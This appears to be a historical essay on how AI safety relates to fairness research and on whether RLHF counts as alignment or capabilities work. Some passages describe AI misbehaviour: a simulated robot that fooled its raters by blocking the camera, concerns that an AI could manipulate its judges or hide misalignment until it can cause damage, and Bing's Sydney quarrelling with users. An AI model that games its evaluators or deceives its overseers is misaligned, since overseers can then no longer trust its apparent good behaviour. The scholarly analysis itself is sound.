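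Some complaints about COMPAS have little to do with its objective. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis partly with the help of a COMPAS score, and Loomis objected that he could not examine the company's secret method. He would have had the same complaint if his score had been perfectly accurate. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned fairness researchers about the related mistake of modeling the score and the outcome but leaving out the judge who decides what to do with the score.

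It is also debatable whether COMPAS is AI. It scores people from a questionnaire and their criminal records. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well. Anyone who describes COMPAS as an alignment failure has to retroactively classify an actuarial tool as AI and its unfairness as misalignment. I would not call either step illegitimate.

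### One community or two

Fairness research has origins separate from those of AI safety and did not depend on the work of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell showed in 2019 that American psychologists and education researchers were arguing over mathematical definitions of a fair test in the 1960s, when civil rights law made the fairness of college and job tests a public question. By 1971 one of them, Richard Darlington, had shown that several of the definitions conflicted. Computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014, and the FAccT conference grew out of it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) also give the two fields separate starting points, although they think both took their present form in the mid-2010s.

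The separation between AI ethics and AI safety became a public issue in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The four objected within days, arguing that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored the harm that companies were already doing.

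Journalists began asking Bender about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, and she answered that July in a post called *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. She argued that the word implies one community that split, but people who study what automated systems do to workers, defendants and search-engine users had never shared a community or a conversation with people who fear a rogue superintelligence.

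This is well supported as a claim about communities. Roytburg and Miller's finding that many individuals now publish on both subjects doesn't count against it, because the papers they studied start in 2020. Machine ethics is the one awkward case. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists it among the sources of AI ethics, yet Muehlhauser and Helm had presented Friendly AI as a branch of machine ethics. The two histories may therefore share an origin, even if few people in either community remember it.

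Bender's point also depends on the community rule, under which fairness research is clearly not AI safety. Someone using the aim rule could accept everything Bender wrote and still include fairness research, because two groups that never met can have worked on the same problem. Bender would probably first question the shared term "AI", which Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

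Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the genealogy that *Whose Safety?* relies on. They asked why so many organizations treat building AGI as an obvious goal, and traced the ambition to twentieth-century eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argued that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist among people building AGI, and that these people talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability for present harm.

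Gebru and Torres also make a separate engineering argument that deserves more attention than it gets. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a stated task under stated conditions but not one meant to do everything everywhere, so they recommend building systems with defined tasks. This would be a serious objection to AGI whatever its intellectual origins, and it resembles the concern in the 2016 agenda that nobody can list everything that might go wrong on a power grid.

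The genealogy is weaker as a reason for excluding anybody's work. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, and fairness researchers routinely use correlation. The case for exclusion depends on whether the attitudes have survived, and showing that they have requires evidence about people working now. Bristow and colleagues report two replies from the other side, that the label lumps together distinct ideas and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Gebru and Torres were also writing mainly about the drive to build AGI. Some safety researchers want to stop that drive, though many of them came to the subject through the same books and forums as the people building AGI.

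### Claiming the word "safety"

Other critics wanted to change AI safety rather than avoid it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the five problems on the 2016 list. Their newest references date from 2020, so they seem to have written this workshop paper some years before posting it.

Their example for safe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was learning on public roads, and its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check how operators behaved but rarely used it. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", whereas a safety researcher might call this a problem of absent supervision. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the car at any moment but had come to rely on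 it too much to react. Both vehicles had the safety feature that someone following a technical agenda would ask for, but people did not use it.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the contest in which Netflix released customers' viewing records to get better recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over privacy. They point out that a company may know about such a harm and accept it because somebody else bears it. The 2016 agenda defined an accident by what the designer intended, so its definition leaves out harms that the designer foresees and accepts. Raji and Dobbe would also count as side effects the underpayment of people who label training data and the energy that training uses.

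Raji and Dobbe's third case, on scalable oversight, is IBM's Watson system for recommending cancer treatment, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe partly blame the project's failure on Watson's inability to adapt to a new cancer drug. However, they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the end of the project, so the drug cannot be the reason it ended.

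The crashes are the most persuasive part of Raji and Dobbe's paper, and they do not involve discrimination. Accident investigators have looked at training, supervision and company culture for decades. The paper therefore makes a better case for connecting AI safety to the older profession of safety engineering than for merging it with fairness research. Dobbe later made that connection explicit in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which responds to an international report on AI safety from the standpoint of system safety.

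In a July 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote that companies were putting money into AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the important questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They were asking for a different future program, so the editorial is not evidence that fairness researchers had already been doing AI safety, though a later historian could easily cite it that way.

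### Reasons for a narrower field

Safety researchers who exclude fairness from the field usually say that other problems take priority. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that other issues stop mattering once everyone is extinct. When *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks Gebru had raised, he called replacement by a more intelligent species "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". *Whose Safety?* quotes both remarks as signs of how the field ranks harm to Black people.

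Neither remark is a claim that bias falls outside AI safety. Hinton ranks the two on a single scale, which is hard to do with things of different kinds. His ranking supports spending more on one than the other, but making one a separate field requires a further premise, such as that a topic few people take seriously will lose money and attention unless it has its own name. That fear was reasonable in 2015, when many academics regarded the subject as science fiction, but it is harder to justify now that governments hold summits on it.

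Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how likely each side thinks it is that people will lose control of AI. Those who expect this to happen will see work on biased hiring software as futile, while those who think the chance is negligible will see the safety agenda as a distraction from people whom software is hurting today. On this account, the two groups could share the same values and still draw different boundaries around AI safety, although Bristow and colleagues think their values differ too. They describe safety researchers as mostly concerned with the total good, including that of future generations, and ethics researchers as giving priority to the worst off.

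Fairness research can rate well even when judged by a narrow aim. Critch scored research areas by how much they would help humanity survive, and gave fairness in machine learning 6 out of 10 and robustness only 1.

### What the labels hide

Bristow and colleagues object to the names on both sides. They argue that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by biased software is not a safety failure. They find "ethics" misleading because effective altruism and longtermism are also positions in moral philosophy, and because people often reduce the word to a checklist of faults in models. They also object to "alignment" because it can be a euphemism, as when someone calls a biased decision about a job or credit a mere misalignment, and because it suggests that two well-defined things only need lining up. The COMPAS dispute illustrates this last problem, since there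 was no single preference to align the program with.

They use the capitalized words Ethics and Alignment to name stereotypes that they reject. Real researchers disagree within each camp, and many fit neither. The two sides also support many of the same policies, and both think technology companies take their responsibilities too lightly.

The quarrel persists partly because each side has something to lose. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe it as a struggle over funding and public attention, and they use the term "boundary work" for policing who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers have more money and better access to governments. According to Bristow and colleagues, some safety researchers deny that this imbalance exists.

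Some of the motives are better evidenced than others. Bender, Gebru and Torres openly reject the lineage, and Tegmark and Hinton are just as open about their priorities. Competition for money is harder to attribute to anyone in particular, because few people give it as their own reason and many give it as their opponents'. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) recommends inferring the camps' motives from their choice of words, such as "safety" or "ethics", but people mostly pick up such words from their colleagues. A book about alignment certainly gains breadth and legitimacy from including harms that have already happened, but this doesn't prove that Christian included them for that reason.

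The two fields may also have separated without anyone planning it, because people who don't trust each other's evidence tend to form separate fields. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and found that those with technical backgrounds placed less value on studies of human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines.

### The British institute changes its name

Governments have also had to decide whether AI safety includes bias and discrimination. Britain has done so twice, and the first time, in 2023, it included them. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published that November, said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to losing control of AI completely. The institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed biased outputs and systemic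 discrimination among the things it would test for. MPs asked Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the November 2023 AI summit, whether bias and discrimination were dimensions of safety. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he replied, "We very much see them as dimensions of safety."

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported a fairness experiment in which a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose career advice because it could affect what a person earns.

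A year later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work would not change. Ten days later a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

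The word "always" in the statement is wrong, as the institute's own publications show. The record does support the weaker claim that bias was never the institute's main focus and was perhaps already becoming less of a priority by February 2024, when the institute planned to concentrate its work on society on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. But the statement went further and revised the institute's history to fit its new remit, less than sixteen months after its launch and while its first chair, Ian Hogarth, still held the post.

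The government's new boundary excludes discrimination by systems working as their owners intended, but includes both present harms and possible future catastrophes. The institute's priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse, which people already commit with AI, along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Kyle's statement also kept the danger that models might cause harm without human direction, citing the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. That edition also had a section on bias, which the statement did not mention. Neither the Safety Conception nor the Catastrophic Conception draws the boundary where the government did.

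Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in the department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. This arrangement has some merit, and Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions settle differences over priorities by giving different teams different concerns. But the challenge began with about £400,000 in grants, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million.

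Politics probably affected the timing. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had warned against being too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Kyle said something very similar. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute was more worried about the new partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory, because it regards the most advanced models as a security risk in their own right.

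### The scope of the 2026 report

The International AI Safety Report has moved in a similar direction. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio (2026) and 91 co-authors review the capabilities, "emerging risks" and safety of general-purpose AI, but no longer give bias its own section. The risks they examine include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, unreliable systems, loss of control, lost jobs and threats to human autonomy.

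Because the report covers only "general-purpose" AI, it would exclude the two best-known cases in fairness research even if it had a long chapter on discrimination. COMPAS and the hospital program that Obermeyer studied each do one job. This scope is a reasonable way to keep a survey manageable. It becomes misleading only when readers take the contents of a report with "AI safety" in its title as a definition of the field.

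*Whose Safety?* reports that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers mostly set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have none for discrimination. The two exceptions it finds are Nvidia, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and the Canadian company Cohere, which counts discriminatory results among the harms that can come from ordinary use.

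## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment success

Unlike fairness research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its modern form on safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, whose members presented it as progress on alignment. They also described problems they did not expect it to solve and credited earlier researchers who had taught machines through human judgments for other reasons.

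### How RLHF works

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't define a good answer. RLHF makes use of this in three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. A second network learns to give each answer a score, or reward, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher.
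3. Train the language model. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Developers usually begin by training the language model to imitate answers that people wrote, and the result is the starting model for step 3.

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If two answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that a person prefers a is

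P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

With rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

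Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the starting model's probability. The third step maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 2 and 1. With no penalty, the best policy is always to give the first answer. With β = 1 it gives the first answer 73% of the time, with β = 5 only 55%, and with β = 0.2 more than 99%.

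Researchers hold the model back because the reward model only estimates what people want. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a range of models to write summaries, using different penalties. A little optimization improved the summaries. With much more, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering.

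### Robots and video games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, not to write text, and they did not use this penalty. The agents never saw the true reward or the game score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds.

On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences between the methods mean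 little.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task for which the simulator had no reward. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while practicing for about 70 simulated hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand and got a less elegant flip. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, so the evidence that non-experts could teach an agent comes from the contractors' results.

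The researchers kept asking for comparisons throughout training instead of using a drift penalty. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model had to extrapolate to situations that nobody had judged. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and hit the ball back and forth indefinitely.

OpenAI announced the project as "One step towards building safe AI systems" and called it representative of its safety team's work. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presented it as technical AI safety and referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and Christiano had worked on both that paper and the new one. The press also presented the project as safety work, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

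The first reason the paper gives for the work is to make reinforcement learning more widely useful. Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where someone could specify a reward, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that removing this limit would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They raised their concern about misalignment a paragraph later, citing Bostrom, Russell and the 2016 agenda. Both motives were therefore part of the project from the beginning.

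### Summaries

By 2020 the work at OpenAI had moved to language. To train a model to summarize Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. After training on human feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote summaries that people preferred to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

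Part of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for this, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. A harder problem is that the imitating models learned from summaries by ordinary Reddit users, while the feedback came from paid workers whom the researchers had trained and supervised. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality written summaries. Their experiment shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much of the gain came from learning from comparisons and how much from better data.

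"Learning to summarize from human feedback" described its methods as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". A summarizer that makes up facts does little damage, because anyone can check the original post, but the paper said that more capable systems would likely make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with more requests for stories. The resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

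OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The researchers then ran the reinforcement learning step on 31,000 prompts. This step made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect they called an "alignment tax", and they reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

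Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was also given examples of what to do. A model trained only to imitate contractors' answers also did better than GPT-3, so imitation explains some of the improvement. Raters preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time, so training on human comparisons of answers added a good deal.

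Evidence that InstructGPT did less harm is weaker. On tasks where an answer should use only the information provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. When instructed to produce toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased. These results are unsurprising, because the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm during training.

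Ouyang and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's Alignment team, wrote that they had "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world". They calculated that training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. From this they concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than building larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

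In a footnote, the OpenAI researchers explain why their work counts as alignment research even though companies already used human data to adapt models to their products. They write that those companies want a model that does well at a specific use, whereas OpenAI's team wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. The researchers were applying the rule of stated aim to their own work. A historian who classified by method would have trouble separating the two kinds of work, since both might train a model in exactly the same way.

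When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### What RLHF was not supposed to solve

The researchers expected RLHF to help when people could recognize what they wanted but could not write it down as a goal. They also said from the start that it depended on how well people judged the results. OpenAI's 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the image to make depth easier to see, but a fix like that requires someone to notice the problem.

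Christiano explained the limit more generally in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He was interested in RLHF partly because it was "the most basic thing you can do" and made clear the necessary assumption that a person can tell which of two behaviors is better. He thought better methods probably existed, though they might mainly save human time.

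He gave the example of an AI that writes emails for its user. The user can say which of two drafts sounds better, but an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may predict much better which one will get a reply. Waiting to see whether a reply comes makes the comparison easier, but a longer wait also gives the AI more opportunity to manipulate whatever the user is judging by. For some tasks, such as drafting an infrastructure bill, people might not be able to make the comparison at all.

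Ouyang and colleagues said their work did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems, but they called RLHF a building block in several proposals for dealing with them. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to extend human feedback to tasks that people can't easily evaluate, perhaps by training other AI systems to help, but neither group reported having done this.

The 2022 paper also lists problems unrelated to superhuman machines. InstructGPT learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that these were the right preferences, and they thought no system could satisfy everyone's. They described their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and said that perhaps the greatest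 limitation was that the models followed harmful instructions. They also wrote that alignment techniques were "not a panacea" and that making models better at following instructions made them easier to misuse.

The researchers reported success at getting systems to do things that people could check. A historian can call that an alignment success without saying that RLHF solved alignment. RLHF's developers had already said that it fails when people can't judge the result, so a critic who makes this point is repeating theirs.

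### TAMER and other ancestors

Nine years before the backflip, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict that person's reactions. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) identifies three distinctive features:

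- People react a moment late, so TAMER works out which recent actions the feedback was about.
- It builds a model that predicts the person's feedback.
- It chooses whichever action it expects the person to reward most, without calculating what will happen afterward.

Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was already considering long-term effects, so the last feature is less shortsighted than it may look. If a trainer approves of a move because it will help later, the agent doesn't have to work out the later benefit itself.

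The central idea of both TAMER and RLHF is to learn a model of human judgments and use it in place of a programmed reward, but TAMER asks people to rate actions rather than compare clips. Knox and Stone wanted to let people with no programming skills teach agents, and to reduce the number of trials agents needed. "Alignment" did not come into use as a name for the problem until six years after TAMER.

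TAMER had predecessors too. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions clicker training and Cobot, a software agent that learned from reward and punishment while talking to people in an online text world. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues also used human feedback to train the controller of an artificial limb.

Other researchers had already used comparisons. In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method for learning from preferences, which they developed over the next few years. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as that later work, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. The earlier experiments used much simpler tasks and hand-chosen features. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning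 Tasks* (2019) describes the 2017 work as extending existing preference-based methods to deep learning.

Several other parts of RLHF came from elsewhere. The preference formula is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to research on "learning to rank", which engineers used to order search results. They took the drift penalty from a 2019 paper on dialogue by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

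### A history that begins in 1662

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, go back much further. They trace RLHF to three traditions:

- Philosophy and economics supplied the idea that people can measure and compare preferences. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised weighing how good or bad an outcome would be together with its probability. Bentham, the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed this into mathematics.
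- Psychology supplied "reward" and "reinforcement", from experiments by Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner on how animals learn.
- Control engineering supplied the methods for maximizing reward over time, especially Richard Bellman's equations from the 1950s.

Lambert and colleagues use this history to criticize current practice. They argue that RLHF took mathematics designed for problems with an exact definition of success, such as minimizing a machine's energy use, and applied it to human preferences without resolving the difficulties that preferences raise. Preferences change over time and depend on how the options are presented, and economists have long disputed whether different people's preferences can be added together. Lambert and colleagues want developers to test reward models and disclose more about them.

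Some links in this history are much stronger than others. The influence of Bellman's equations is easy to document because reinforcement learning algorithms use them. The *Port-Royal Logic* is connected to RLHF through three centuries of decision theory, and people can build a reward model without having read it. Lambert and colleagues partly allow for this difference by distinguishing continuous technical development from conceptual links in their timeline. If a conceptual link were enough to make work part of RLHF's history, that history would include most of economics.

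### Starting the story in 2017

In a history that begins with the 2017 paper, all the important people work on safety. Researchers worried about misaligned AI publish an agenda in 2016, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety teams invent a way to teach machines what people want, and five years later that method makes language models follow instructions. If the history begins with TAMER instead, safety researchers appear halfway through and make an existing idea work on much larger systems.

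Lambert's textbook includes both versions. His short history of the field begins with TAMER but calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference", and he says he deliberately concentrated on work that led to ChatGPT. He places the use of reward models to study alignment, "rather than just a tool for solving RL problems", after the 2017 work. That is a little late, since Christiano and colleagues discussed misalignment in that paper's introduction and both laboratories announced the project as safety research.

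The evidence suggests that the idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback predates the safety teams' work on it, and that those teams deserve credit for making it work at scale. Christiano and colleagues wrote that "This basic approach has been considered previously" and named scaling it up as their main contribution.

Even that step might soon have happened without them. In September 2017, three months after their paper, *Deep TAMER* combined Knox and Stone's method with deep neural networks. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. But playing Bowling is very different from what a chatbot does, and OpenAI ran the large experiments that led to ChatGPT.

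## The case for recounting RLHF as capabilities research

ChatGPT's success made people ask whether the method behind it had been alignment research at all. Two weeks after the release, Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, described hearing that RLHF was a promising alignment strategy, that it wouldn't work, and that it "is just capabilities research". Buck thought people were muddling several questions together. Critics have mostly used four arguments:

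- Money: RLHF made language models profitable and so sped up investment in AI.
- Usefulness: it makes models more helpful without giving anyone much control over their goals.
- Inevitability: companies would have built it anyway, so it was never distinctively safety work.
- Concealment: it trains models to look good, which hides misalignment instead of removing it.

### Doubts before ChatGPT

Safety researchers began calling RLHF capabilities work before it made a fortune. This timing is evidence against the suspicion that they were disowning it to escape blame, one of the motives Gieryn described.

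The plainest early statement comes from a 2022 LessWrong thread in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts. The participants discuss InstructGPT and a model from Redwood Research, a safety group, but not ChatGPT, so they were almost certainly writing before its release. Marks had explained how RLHF might be part of a solution to alignment. Another participant answered that big companies would use RLHF by default, because their products would embarrass them otherwise. The participant argued that safety researchers who developed it for these companies were helping them get to market sooner and freeing their staff for other capabilities work. The participant therefore suggested thinking of RLHF as capabilities research, but apologized for perhaps repeating a discussion that others had already "had to death".

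*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (June 2022) contains a checklist for judging whether a project improves safety more than it improves general ability. It lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as general capabilities, alongside reasoning and planning. InstructGPT's main improvements over GPT-3 were in following instructions and being helpful. Supporters of the same test also objected to learning from human preferences in general, arguing that people prefer smarter models and that companies had been collecting similar comparisons for years to improve translation, advertising and search.

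The concealment argument is just as old. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an Alignment Forum essay that predates ChatGPT, calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* presented InstructGPT as proof that alignment had many easy gains still to be made, and expressed hope that other companies would invest more in alignment.

All four arguments were therefore circulating before ChatGPT, though mostly among readers of the same few forums. The release gave them a much bigger audience. It also changed the evidence for the argument about money, which had been a forecast until then. In January 2023, one critic recalled having spent two years telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. This recollection is weaker evidence than a dated post, but it is consistent with the 2022 thread.

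### Christiano's defense

Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work on RLHF, defended it in January 2023. Since 2015 he had believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop.

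He was more interested in fixes such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they could not judge alone. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought the whole approach was impractical because human judgments cost too much. He worked on RLHF to show that they were wrong and to get people started on the harder problems.

Christiano's account of the project includes some details that the published papers lack. He first considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried the method on a language model and found the results too weak to pursue on a larger scale. He had hoped to finish a language version by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Geoffrey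 Irving, who wanted to move on from RLHF to having AI systems debate each other, built a larger team in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

He gave several reasons why the work had been worth doing as alignment research. Few people will listen to a warning that RLHF cannot fix some problem if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. More ambitious proposals need the same parts, especially a reward learned from judgments that are expensive to collect. Researchers who only write theory don't learn how to make an alignment method work in practice.

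He answered the argument about money by saying that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that companies had cruder fixes for the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more commercially over time, but he also expected it to become more certain that somebody else would develop it. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top 10, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

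Christiano rejected any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wrote that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research. In his view, a project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model not telling its users something it knows. He thus gave up the method rule, which was the easiest way to count all later work on RLHF as alignment research.

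### The ten-billion-dollar argument

A commenter on Christiano's post was baffled that he could call RLHF commercially unimportant so soon after ChatGPT's release. The commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They also thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, which did as much for capabilities research as an extra investment of about $10 billion.

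Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public had not noticed how much language models had already improved. He thought a chatbot trained only on examples of good dialogue would have drawn about as much attention.

Their numbers were closer than their tone suggested. The commenter estimated that companies spent $200 billion to $500 billion a year on AI in total, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed that releasing it had brought advanced AI forward by eight to sixteen weeks. In February, after Reuters reported an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, the commenter raised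 their estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

None of this isolates the contribution of RLHF. Two OpenAI models came closer to a fair comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had written or rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Others pointed out that text-davinci-003 might also have had different training data.

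Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and quarreled with users in early 2023, looked like better evidence for the critics. An outside observer guessed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the commenter concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

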